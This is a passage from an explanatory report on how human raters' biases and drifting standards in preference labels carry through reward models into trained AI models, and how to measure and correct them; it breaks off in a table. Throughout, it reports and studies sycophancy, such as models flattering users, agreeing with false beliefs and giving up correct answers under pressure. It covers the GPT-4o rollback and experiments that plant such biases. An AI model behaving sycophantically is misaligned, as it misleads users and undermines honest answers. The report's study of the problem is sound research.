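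Higher standards also change which comparisons produce a preference. In 2024, the share of votes that picked a winner fell by almost two percentage points a month. If a developer discards "both are bad" votes, later data will contain fewer of the prompts that models handle badly, even if raters' preferences haven't changed.

### When bad replies become rare

Laboratory experiments suggest that raters might become harsher as assistants improve, because people can broaden a category when examples of it become rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a series of dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. At first half the dots came from the blue end, but the share gradually fell to 6%. As blue dots became rare, people started to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they saw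 neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they saw harmless ones as unethical. The effect persisted even when people were warned about it, and when they were instructed and paid to resist it.

If raters of AI replies behave in the same way, they will count milder faults as serious once the serious ones disappear. For example, they might start to find a slightly blunt reply rude once no other replies contain insults. Votes on Chatbot Arena fit this prediction. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters chose "both are bad" in 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Raters who always reject roughly the worst fifth of what they see would produce such figures, although the share fell as low as 13.8% in between.

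Helson's adaptation level, the neutral point that moves with experience, would also rise as replies improved. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving raters queues with the same average quality but different numbers of bad replies. In one queue, nine replies in ten might be worth 70 and the tenth 20, while in the other every reply would be worth the average, 65. Both groups would then judge a reply worth 50. If only the average matters, both groups will rate it the same, but if rarity matters, the group that has seen no bad replies will be harsher.

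Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or normal. When only 10% of the images were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of those on average. Taking the majority of seven judgements raised the miss rate further. If all the cancerous cells were equally hard to spot, each student would spot them 48.9% of the time, and a majority of three would spot them only 48.4% of the time.

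The students had been told how rare cancerous cells were, which gave them a fair reason to lean towards "normal". *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that when people don't know how common something is, feedback after each answer can determine whether rarity leads them to narrow or widen their category for it. Experiments suggest that people tend to narrow the category when they get feedback and widen it when they don't. Raters who compare AI replies rarely learn whether each choice was right, so they seem more likely to widen their categories, unless reviewers' corrections work like feedback.

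The items that companies use to check raters may also shift the raters' standards. In a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform for medical labelling, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells in the ordinary images at 20% but varied it in the images that came with feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary images when half of the feedback images were cancerous than when 20% were. Check items with many examples of flattery might similarly make raters more likely to see flattery in other responses.

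When raters come to count more things as bad, their scores out of seven change, as do their answers to yes-or-no questions such as whether a reply gives harmful advice. Their comparisons also change if they first rule out any reply with a serious fault. Suppose a user asks about changing careers, and reply A recommends resigning while reply B lists some options to explore. In March, when the queue includes replies telling people to empty their savings, a rater finds A bold but acceptable and prefers it. By September, training has removed those replies, and A is the riskiest advice the rater sees all week, so the rater considers it reckless and picks B. If many raters do the same, training will make the assistant more cautious and the next queue even milder. This is an inference from Levari and colleagues' experiments, and nobody appears to have tested it on preference labels.

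### Years of living with AI text

Raters also bring standards from outside work, and AI may be changing those. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite research showing that words typical of ChatGPT became abruptly more common in spontaneous speech within two years of its release, though some may already have been spreading. In the papers that Zamaraeva and colleagues collected, "rather than" appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in 2019 and 0.99 times in 2026. But many of the 2026 authors probably used AI to write, so the increase doesn't show that their own habits changed. Speech is better evidence because people in conversation usually choose their own words.

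More exposure to AI's style could make raters like it better or worse. Bing's raters gave higher marks to websites they had seen before, and if raters pick up an assistant's common phrases, replies that contain them may sound normal. People can also grow tired of a phrase. Zamaraeva and colleagues' two raters found almost no uses of "rather than" from 2019 annoying, compared with about one in ten from 2026. Yet in the preference datasets the researchers examined, raters tended to favour replies containing the phrase. The researchers suggest that it makes a single reply seem careful but irritates people who meet it repeatedly, and a label on one pair of replies can't record that irritation.

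Using AI can shift some preferences within a month. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), about 980 people used an AI every day for a month. The share who would choose to talk to a human about a personal matter fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Among people assigned to discuss personal topics with the AI, it fell from 82.6% to 72.3%, a larger drop than among those assigned other topics. These figures concern the choice between a person and a machine, so they are weak evidence about which style of reply people prefer.

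Changes in raters' standards aren't necessarily errors. If users' tastes change in the same way, newer labels describe what users want better than older ones do. But professional raters read many more AI replies than most users, so their tastes may change sooner or go further. An assistant trained on their labels could drop a phrase that most users still like, or keep a style that raters have learned to accept but most users haven't.

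### Stress as a shared cause

Stress might shift a whole workforce's standards at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that under sustained strain, raters come to favour replies that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without conditions and delay practical advice. The strain might come from labelling harmful content or from preference work itself, since some prompts concern abuse, violence or self-harm.

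Only one of their five predictions concerns raters directly. It is that the more distressing material a rater has seen, the more strongly that rater will prefer unconditional validation. The other four concern the finished assistants:

- The pattern should be strongest when users write about trauma or loneliness and weakest on factual questions.
- Assistants trained with different groups of raters, under different working conditions, should differ most in their replies to distressing prompts.
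- Affected assistants should offer much more validation than practical redirection.
- When a user mentions suicidal thoughts, for example, affected assistants should be more likely to offer support than a stock refusal.

A company could produce all four of these patterns by deliberately training its assistant to be warm, so they can't show that stressed raters are the cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge this, and that testing the prediction about raters requires records that only companies hold. Their planned pilot uses three versions of Tülu 3, a public model whose preference labels came partly from GPT-4o. The pilot can test whether their measures of emotional style work, but not whether stress changes people's choices.

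The hypothesis is plausible but has no direct evidence. The Bing results show that the time of day, and perhaps a festival, can shift many people's marks together, but those marks were for single web pages. The results also don't show whether distress would make raters favor emotional replies. Bing's raters became harsher late at night, so a distressed rater might instead become impatient with such replies.

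Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say it would count against their idea if labels stayed stable over time after controlling for topic, model version and guideline changes, or if there were no drift within sessions. The prediction about exposure needs particular care, because raters who have seen more distressing material have usually also worked longer and seen newer models. A fair test would take raters who started in the same week, randomly assign them queues with different amounts of distressing material, and then have them all judge the same pairs of replies.

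### Drift and changes that resemble it

Labels can change over time even if raters' standards don't, because raters learn the task, companies rewrite their guidelines, and the replies being rated change.

| What changed | Likely pattern in the labels | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Raters learned the task | Rapid change at first, then little | Do raters catch more plain errors than before? |
| The guidelines | A jump on a known date, on every project that uses them | Do raters still working under the old version show the same jump? |
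| The mix of replies | Different averages, but the same labels for the same pairs | Do old pairs get the same labels when raters see them again? |
| The raters' standard | Different labels for the same pairs, under the same guidelines | Does the change continue after raters have mastered the task? |

Learning is the hardest of these to separate from drift when there is no right answer. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people described attempts at social influence, including their likely consequences, and later described them again. In 335 cases they changed their wording towards saying what might happen, and in 74 towards saying what definitely would. The researchers treat such changes as a possible sign of growing competence, but raters who were gradually picking up a habit of hedging would produce the same pattern. Showing these raters some cases with known outcomes could distinguish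 competence from habit, because competent raters would hedge only where the outcome was in doubt.

A change in the mix of replies can hide drift as well as look like it. Suppose a rater gives warm replies a 6 and curt ones a 4, and the share of warm replies rises from 50% to 80%. Without drift, the average mark should rise from 5 to 5.6. If it rises only to 5.2, the rater has become stricter by 0.4 points on average, even though the average went up. The new mix may itself have made the rater stricter, as Levari and colleagues' results would suggest. With this in mind, Zamaraeva and colleagues kept some passages from 2019 in their second batch, so that it would still include uses of "rather than" that annoyed nobody.

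## Does the bias survive into the trained assistant?

A bias in the labels reaches users only if the reward model learns it and training then changes how the assistant writes. Researchers have analyzed these steps most fully for *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically when raters' preference for agreement makes an assistant agree more often. The same reasoning applies to any feature that a reply either has or lacks, such as a hedge or a web link.

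### From a biased choice to a reward gap

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and guesses that it does. Some replies agree and others correct the user. Comparing two agreeing replies, or two correcting ones, can't raise one group's scores above the other's. Only mixed pairs can. For each mixed pair, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the share of raters who choose the agreeing reply into a gap in score:

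gap = ln(share / (1 − share))

If 52.4% choose it, the gap is ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias by averaging these gaps over all mixed pairs. They prove that this average equals the difference between the two groups' average scores in the reward model, given unlimited labels and raters whose choices fit the formula exactly. Under those conditions, the reward model learns even a tiny bias in full.

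A reward model can score agreement lower on average even when agreement wins most of the votes. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies win 60% of the votes against a correction, and the tenth, which contains dangerous advice, wins 1%. Agreement then wins 54% of the votes on average, but its average reward gap over the correction, in log-odds, is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09.

When raters' choices don't fit the formula, a small bias may not survive. If all the vote shares and the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, the proof guarantees a reward gap of at least the raters' bias minus about 11 times the model's average prediction error. So a bias of 0.096 is certain to survive only if the predictions are within about 0.9 percentage points of the true shares on average. It may well survive larger errors, but the proof doesn't cover them.

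### From a reward gap to a habit

During training, the assistant gains by scoring well and pays a penalty for moving away from its starting model. The ideal solution to this problem is

new probability of a reply = old probability × exp(k × reward) / Z

Here k is the *optimisation strength*, 1 divided by the penalty coefficient β from the first section. A β of 0.1 therefore means a strength of 10. Z is the average of exp(k × reward) over the starting model's replies, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

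Training therefore changes how often a feature appears by the covariance between having the feature and exp(k × reward), divided by Z. This covariance is positive, and the feature becomes more common, exactly when the starting model's replies with the feature have a higher average exp(k × reward) than its replies without it.

For a feature that a reply has or lacks, let p be its share of the starting model's replies. Let M₁ be the average of exp(k × reward) among replies with the feature, and M₀ the average among the rest. Then

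change in share = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / (pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀)

The 52.4% preference, which is also the size of the slight preference for overused words in Juzek and Ward's experiment, gives a reward gap of 0.096. If half the starting model's replies have the feature and this gap is the only difference in score, then at strength 10, M₁ is exp(0.96), or 2.61, and M₀ is 1. The feature's share of replies rises by 0.25 × 1.61 / 1.81, or 0.22, from 50% to about 72%. At strength 30 it reaches about 95%.

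Training has no effect on a feature if p is 0 or 1, because the replies don't differ in that feature. When p is close to 0 or 1, training at strength 10 has little effect. A feature that appears in 1% of the starting model's replies rises only to 2.6%, and a feature in 99% rises to 99.6%. Shapira and colleagues point out that a starting model that is sure of its facts, whatever the user believes, gives raters' bias almost nothing to amplify. At strength 30, however, a feature that starts at 1% rises to 15%. Three rounds at strength 10 would have the same effect as one at strength 30 if the bias stayed the same and each round started from the previous round's assistant.

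Strong optimisation also gives more weight to the highest-scoring replies, which can reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10%, which are excellent, score 2. If agreeing replies and corrections start out equally common, agreement rises from 50% to 62% of replies at optimisation strength 1. At strength 3 it falls to 33%, because the excellent corrections now get most of the weight. The average bias in the labels determines whether agreement rises or falls only when optimisation is weak.

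### How much closeness to the starting model helps

The strongest objection to the example is that no real assistant moves as far from its starting model as a strength of 10 or 30 might imply. Suppose that, apart from the feature, the scores of the starting model's replies to a prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In the ideal solution, a strength of 10 raises the average score by ten standard deviations. The starting model would practically never write replies that score so high, so real training stops far short of that. If training raised the average by three standard deviations, the effective strength would be 3, and the feature's frequency would rise from 50% to only 57%.

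But if the scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, a rise of three standard deviations would correspond to a strength of 10, and the feature would reach 72%. So how far a small bias spreads depends on its size relative to the other differences in score. A slight preference for hedging matters most on prompts where the replies are otherwise about equally good, as they often are for advice or comfort.

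A developer who strengthens the penalty to hold back an unwanted habit also holds back the improvements that the labels were meant to bring.

### Flattery in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement. They took questions about trivia and common misconceptions, and added either a user's tentative guess or, after the model had answered, a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 128 replies, half when told to support the user and half when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, trained on people's comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies.

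On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. This share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones did no better. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, which means these models reward accuracy more often than flattery. The researchers acknowledge that the two sets of instructions may have produced different styles, so some of the gap could come from higher scores for an encouraging tone.

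They next tried *best-of-N* selection, which draws N replies from an assistant and keeps the one with the highest score. As N grew, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less often on the other prompts. This is nearly true by definition, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the replies. But a different model had written the replies used for sorting, so the bias does carry over from one model's writing to another's. They also found that a version of Llama 3 was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

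None of this measures bias in the raters, so the paper relies on an earlier analysis of human preference data by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. In that data, raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters might favour such replies because they seem kinder, or because the rater shares the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the replies. Anthropic's raters did both in 2022.

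### The proposed correction

The same mathematics gives a remedy. Whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty from its reward:

penalty = (1/k) × ln(M₁/M₀), or zero if that is negative

In the example above the penalty is 0.096, and the feature stays at 50%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all assistants that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model, the one trained with the penalty is closest to what ordinary training would have produced. They didn't train an assistant this way. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and got less sycophancy from best-of-N selection.

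The penalty requires a program that can recognise agreement, and the assistant may learn to exploit that program's mistakes. It also uses the starting model's behaviour as the limit, so if that model already flatters users in 90% of its replies, the trained assistant can do the same without being penalised. Some warmth or caution is appropriate, but there is no particular reason to think the starting model shows the right amount.

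### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering model in 2025 is the best-known case from a widely used product. The company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. OpenAI said the new version not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April, staff changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The next day they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

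The update added users' thumbs ratings as a reward signal and was also meant to make better use of the model's memory of users and of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI blamed the combination for weakening its main signal against flattery, and thought that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's shorter, earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the shift to too much focus on short-term feedback.

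A small change in the signals' weights can reverse the direction of training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal lowers a flattering reply's score by 0.3 and users' ratings raise it by 0.5. With weights of 80% and 20%, flattery lowers the combined score by 0.14, and with weights of 60% and 40%, it raises the score by 0.02. At strength 10, a habit that starts in half of all replies would fall to about 20% under the first mix and rise to 55% under the second. This is also the best reason to doubt that raters' biases always survive, because the main signal offset the bias in the other signals for as long as it was strong enough.

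OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The new model did well on the standard tests, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' approval, a decision it later called wrong. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so a model trained partly to please users was likely to pass.

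The episode is consistent with the mathematics, but it can't be used to measure the size of the effect, because OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published how much each contributed. The users who gave the ratings had also written the prompts, and the conjecture about raters and their own prompts would predict the strongest bias in that case.

### Experiments that plant a bias

Researchers can directly test whether bias in the labels affects an assistant's behaviour by building a known bias into the training data. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an experiment in which the prompts included a user's tentative guess. The researchers began the preferred reply with "Yes, you are right." 80% of the time, and the rejected reply 20% of the time. They fitted a reward model to these pairs and trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on its scores. When they drew 50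 replies to each test prompt, all 50 contained the phrase on 92.67% of the prompts.

The starting model had already learned the phrase from the preferred replies, so the reward model wasn't its only source. But a model that used the phrase in 80% of replies would almost never use it 50 times in a row, and doing so on 93% of prompts would require using it in about 99.8% of replies. Training on the scores probably made a frequent habit nearly universal, although the paper gives no figure for the starting model. When the researchers penalised the reward model for scoring replies with and without the phrase differently, the share of prompts where all 50 replies used it fell to 19.78% in the better of two versions. That method works only when developers already know which feature to look for.

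The trained assistant may show a different bias from the one in the labels. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The researchers asked factual questions that the model answered correctly, then challenged the answers. The model gave up a correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

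Much of the rise came from pairs that no person had judged. Instead, a fixed rule labeled the reply from a 32-billion-parameter model as better than the reply from a much smaller one. The larger model was about 22 times as likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and training on them with the labels reversed produced a rate of 0.6%.

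The pairs contained hardly any flattery. An AI judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of the preferred replies and 6.4% of the rejected ones, and when only one reply endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was preferred 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most linked to the behaviour made almost no difference. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal was spread thinly across the whole dataset.

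A rule that always favours one source is a very pure form of shared bias. If raters who had grown used to one assistant's style kept choosing its replies, training might also pass on that assistant's other habits, including some the raters would have rejected. This is an inference, since the experiment used models instead of people. But the experiment does show that checking individual labels for flattery can miss the problem.

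In one experiment, differences between groups of raters carried over into the trained models. Ali and colleagues used the ratings described earlier to tune seven models separately on the ratings of different groups. An AI judge, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time, then scored the results. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models tuned on white and Black raters' ratings was similar. Models tuned on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those tuned on men's.

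These differences are small, but the researchers used the same number of ratings from each group and found the pattern in all seven models. Conservative and Black raters had rated the replies as more emotionally aware, yet the models tuned on their ratings were, surprisingly, less so. Perhaps generous raters provide fewer examples of what to avoid. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that a group's leaning will reappear in the assistant in the same form.

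### Flattery that was there already

The strongest evidence against blaming raters is that assistants may be sycophantic before they see any preference labels. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. The table gives their sycophancy scores, as percentages, just before and just after preference training. Before preference training, the models had learned to predict text and then to imitate example answers.

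| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Shares the opinion the user has stated | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Flatters or spares the user in personal matters | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In every comparison, at least 92% of the later score was already present before preference training. The models also saw 7 to 43 times as many examples while imitating model answers as in preference training, and the datasets most strongly associated with sycophancy came from that earlier stage.

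The formula predicts part of this. A model that already echoes users in 92% of its replies has little room to rise, so even a strong push toward agreement would add only a few points. Tülu 3's rise on the opinion test, from 84.8% to 92.0%, roughly doubles the odds of agreement, and the same increase in odds would take a model from 50% to 67%. But four scores fell, which a general preference for agreement can't explain.

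The two studies of OLMo 3 seem to conflict, since Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy more than doubled at the stage where Yang and colleagues found a rise of 3.3 points. But Blank and colleagues used short challenges to multiple-choice answers, while Yang and colleagues used a series of increasingly forceful objections, some with citations, and the model already gave in to these most of the time. On tests of this kind, both studies found that Tülu 3's sycophancy fell slightly during preference training.

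Neither study can rule out human raters as a source of the bias. According to Blank and colleagues, a GPT model chose the winners in Tülu 3's preference data, and the winners in OLMo 3's data came mostly from a GPT judge and the rule that favoured a larger model. But AI models that had themselves gone through preference training wrote many of the answers. Yang and colleagues accept that raters' biases may have entered this way, and that results from such small models may not hold for larger ones.

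Human habits can also enter a model through the training examples people write. In *Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022), 73 online workers wrote reading-comprehension questions. Models trained on questions by the workers who relied most on mental shortcuts did worse on other people's questions. If a company's raters write model answers in the style they also reward, the assistant learns that style from both the answers and the labels, and the labels add less to it than they otherwise would.

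### From flattery to the other biases

The steps from reward to behaviour are the same whatever the feature. The evidence for each bias is not.

| Bias | In people's labels | In the reward model | In the trained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the user | Found in preference data | Found on 30–40% of test prompts | Higher after training in some models, lower in others |
| Group differences | Found in ratings of single replies | Not measured separately | Small differences in one experiment |
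| Conventions learned at work | Strong in hate-speech labelling | Not tested | Suspected in InstructGPT's hedging |
| Anchoring | Found in search ratings and theme labels | Not tested | Not tested |
| Drift | Found in votes that reject both replies | Not tested | Not tested |

For anchoring, the main doubt is whether the reward model learns the bias. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists effects of what comes first and last among the biases that probably affect raters' preferences, and so reward models. But the reward model's only input is the prompt and the replies, so it can pick up a bias from suggested labels only if the suggestions tend to favour some feature of the text, such as length in the earlier example.

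Conventions meet this condition more easily, because a habit such as rewarding hedges depends on the text itself. The same would be true of the preference for emotional validation that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect in stressed raters, though they have no data from a trained model.

Drift may partly cancel before it reaches the assistant. If 60% of raters preferred the warmer reply last year and 40% do now, a reward model trained on equal numbers of old and new labels will learn no preference for either reply. If the developer trains only on the new labels, the model will learn a reward gap of about 0.4 against the warmer reply. How much drift reaches the assistant therefore depends on which months of labels the developer uses.

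## How bias is measured and corrected without a correct answer

The career question has no correct answer, so a developer can't count raters' mistakes. Instead, the developer can collect labels under two conditions and compare them, for example by swapping the sides on which the replies appear or by having the same rater label them again six months later. The comparison shows only biases that differ between the conditions.

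### Changing the order, the date or the rater

Swapping the replies measures position bias. Half the raters see reply A on the left, and the other half see it on the right. If 70% choose A when it is on the left and 55% when it is on the right, a Bradley–Terry model gives A a lead of 0.85 on the left and 0.20 on the right, measured in log-odds. The average, 0.52, is A's lead without the effect of position. Half the difference, 0.32, is the advantage of being on the left, which would give one of two equal replies 58% of the votes. The 0.52 may still include other biases, such as a preference for longer replies, because A is the same length on either side.

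Hidden repeats measure how consistent raters are. Raters see some pairs a second time without being told, and the company counts how many choices change. The direction of the changes matters as much as the number. Suppose a company repeats 100 pairs after six months, each with a warm reply and a brisk one, and 30 choices change. If raters are only making random errors, about 15 choices should go each way. If 24 go from warm to brisk and 6 from brisk to warm, raters' taste for warmth has probably weakened, because random errors would produce a split at least this uneven only about 1 time in 700.

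Repeated items placed in the same batch, as in Zamaraeva and colleagues' study, can't reveal changes between batches. If the repeats come too close together, raters may remember their first answer. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a reasonable compromise, in which people scored the same items in sessions about a week apart, with a new random order each time. Repeats can't reveal a habit that the rater had on both occasions, however they are timed.

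Ghafouri and colleagues match each kind of check to the problem it can detect. Repeating an item in a later session can reveal non-attitudes, rewording it can reveal constructed preferences, and shuffling the order can reveal raters who do just enough to pass. None of these checks will show that two groups interpret "helpful" differently. To detect that, developers need to know who the raters are and ask several questions about each quality.

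Having raters score some of the same replies makes it possible to distinguish a strict rater from a batch of poor replies. Suppose one rater gives a batch of replies an average of 60, and another gives a different batch 66. The second rater may be more generous or may have seen better replies. If 20 replies appear in both batches and the second rater scores them 5 points higher on average, generosity accounts for about 5 of the 6 points. This comparison measures only how the two raters differ from each other, so it can't detect whether both are too generous.

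### The frozen reference set

Re-marking a frozen set of old replies shows how much raters' standards have drifted over time. Suppose a company keeps 400 of an old model's replies, which averaged 60 in spring. In autumn a new model's replies average 65, an apparent gain of 5 points. But when raters mark the 400 old replies again, they now average 63. The old replies haven't changed, so the raters have become about 3 points more generous, and only about 2 of the 5 points are improvement.

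The subtraction works only if drift affects all replies equally. Suppose half the frozen replies are warm and half are plain, and raters now score the warm ones 6 points higher than they did in spring but the plain ones the same. The frozen average still rises by 3. But if the new model writes only warm replies, its score of 65 includes 6 points of drift, and its replies would have scored 59 in spring, slightly below the old model's. The company should therefore measure drift separately for warm and plain replies, long and short ones, and any other quality on which the two models differ.

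A small frozen set is too noisy to detect moderate drift in people. If a rater's marks for the same reply typically vary by 10 points between occasions, the change in the average of 400 replies has a standard error of 10 × √2 / √400, or 0.7 points. With 20 replies it is 3.2 points, larger than the drift in the example. Small sets can work for AI judges, whose standards sometimes change abruptly. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score student essays and compared five pairs of model versions. A frozen set of 20 essays was enough to detect the change in severity in four pairs, but detecting the smallest change took about 100.

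Frozen replies can also become outdated. A reply that recommended a good piece of software in 2024 may be bad advice in 2026, and raters would then be right to mark it down. Raters may also start to recognise the frozen items, especially if reviewers use them to check performance. Labelling the old and new models' replies side by side in the same sessions avoids the need to store old marks, but it means paying to have the old replies labelled again.

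Without such a check, companies can accidentally compare old labels with new ones. Thomas and colleagues point out that a new version of a search engine often returns pages that nobody has labelled. Raters then label those pages hours, days or years after they labelled the old version's pages, and any shift in standards counts for or against the new version.

### Separating the rater from the reply

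A company that records who gave each label, and when, can estimate several influences at once. The usual tool is a *mixed-effects model*:

mark = reply's quality + rater's generosity + a × labels already given this session + b × months since the start + random error

The effects a and b are the same for every rater. The model treats each rater's generosity as a draw from a bell curve, which pulls the estimate for someone with few labels towards the average. Thomas and colleagues used such a model to measure how time of day and long sessions affected Bing's raters. Each label a rater had already given in a session added about 0.013 points to the next one, on a 100-point scale, so the hundredth label would be about 1.3 points higher than the first for a page of the same quality.

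The estimate of b is trustworthy only if the same replies, or replies of the same quality, appear in different months. Otherwise a steady improvement in the assistant looks just like growing generosity. For comparisons, the rater's generosity cancels, but a change in taste doesn't:

log-odds of choosing A = (r_A − r_B) + left-side advantage + d × months × (A's length − B's length)

If d is 0.05 for every 100 words, a reply that is 100 words longer gains 0.3 after six months, enough to raise the share of comparisons it wins from 50% to 57%. The formula can detect a growing preference for length, but any preference raters had at the start is already included in r_A and r_B and can't be separated from quality.

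Exam boards have long used a model designed for raters who give marks on a scale. The *many-facet Rasch model* takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, and John Linacre extended it to raters in 1989. It describes a rater hesitating between two neighbouring marks, such as 5 and 6:

log(probability of 6 / probability of 5) = reply's quality − rater's severity − threshold for a 6

Suppose the quality is 1.5, the rater's severity is 0.5 and the threshold for giving a 6 rather than a 5 is 0.4. Subtracting the severity and the threshold from the quality leaves 0.6, which means that a rater who gives either a 5 or a 6 will give the 6 about 65% of the time. A stricter rater, with a severity of 1.5, will do so 40% of the time. Each mark has its own threshold because the steps between marks needn't be equal. For example, many raters give a 6 easily but hardly ever a 7.

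To detect drift, the model needs another term:

log(probability of 6 / probability of 5) = reply's quality − rater's severity − rater's change in severity by that date − threshold for a 6

If the first rater has become stricter by 0.5 since March, the result falls from 0.6 to 0.1, and the chance that they give a 6 rather than a 5 falls from 65% to 52%. A company can estimate this term for each rater if raters keep marking some of the same replies. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) adds a term for the quality that raters are scoring, since high marks may be harder to get for some qualities than for others.

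*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) explains that when labels don't fit the formula, a Rasch analyst treats the misfit as a sign that something is wrong with a rater or a question, whereas most statisticians would change the formula. This makes the method strict about what counts as a measurement, but it also requires someone to write questions that cover the quality being measured in orderly steps, and to test them before labelling begins. A company that collects only a preference and an overall mark has done little of that work.

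### Why agreement isn't enough

Raters can agree closely and still be using a faulty scale. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer ten questions about social media comments, such as whether a comment is insulting or calls for violence. On the violence question, the models' agreement was 0.758, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Moving up to "strongly agree" should take a more violent comment than moving up to "agree", but the thresholds between answers didn't rise in order, so some of the answers between the extremes didn't mark separate levels of violence. Three of the ten questions had disordered thresholds.

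Correlation has a similar weakness because it ignores strictness. If one judge gives three essays 400, 500 and 600, and another gives them 600, 700 and 800, the correlation is perfect although the judges differ by 200 points on every essay. Sunkavalli found that the 12 models all correlated similarly with human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their strictness differed by up to 219 points on Brazilian practice essays marked out of 1,000.

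High agreement can also come from a habit raters share, as when the entry test turned away careful applicants who disagreed with the company about hedging.

A drift that affects every rater equally can't be detected from the marks alone, because the Rasch formula uses only the difference between a reply's quality and a rater's severity. If every rater becomes stricter by 0.5, the marks look exactly as they would if every reply had become worse by 0.5. Software separates the two by making an assumption, usually that the average severity is zero, so a change in the average rater never appears in the results. A company that labels only new replies with its current raters can't detect this kind of drift, however much data it has.

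Without a correct answer, something outside the current labels has to stay fixed. A frozen set of old replies works if their quality is assumed to stay the same. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026) keeps the rater fixed instead. It uses machine reviews as the fixed point to study whether human reviewers' taste has drifted in 124,000 reviews for the machine learning conference ICLR. An unchanging program can't get tired or bored. But if the papers change in a way that the program misjudges, the gap between its scores and people's will change even when people's standards haven't. The study's author withdrew seven findings.

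Where right answers exist, they make a better reference. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) tested AI judges on answers already known to be right or wrong. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judges gave right answers an average of 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32. When they were shown the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, so the gap grew from 1.59 to 3.30. Without the correct answer, the judges had scored wrong answers too high and right ones too low. A labelling company can similarly plant pairs with a checkable mistake and measure how often its raters catch it, but this won't show whether they value warmth too highly.

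### Aligning the standards of different groups

In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues published a method for comparing groups that use the same scale differently. They had noticed that people in China reported having more say in their government than people in Mexico did, although Mexican voters had recently thrown out a party that had governed for some seventy years. So they also had everyone in the study rate short descriptions of invented people with more or less influence over their government. Because everyone rated the same descriptions, differences in those ratings showed differences in how people used the scale. When the researchers compared each person's answer about themselves with that person's ratings of the descriptions, Mexico ranked above China.

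The descriptions are called *anchoring vignettes*, although they have little to do with anchoring as a bias. An AI company could write a curt, an ordinary and an effusive reply to the career question and ask every rater how warm each one is.

| Reply | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Curt | 2 | 3 |
| Ordinary | 4 | 5 |
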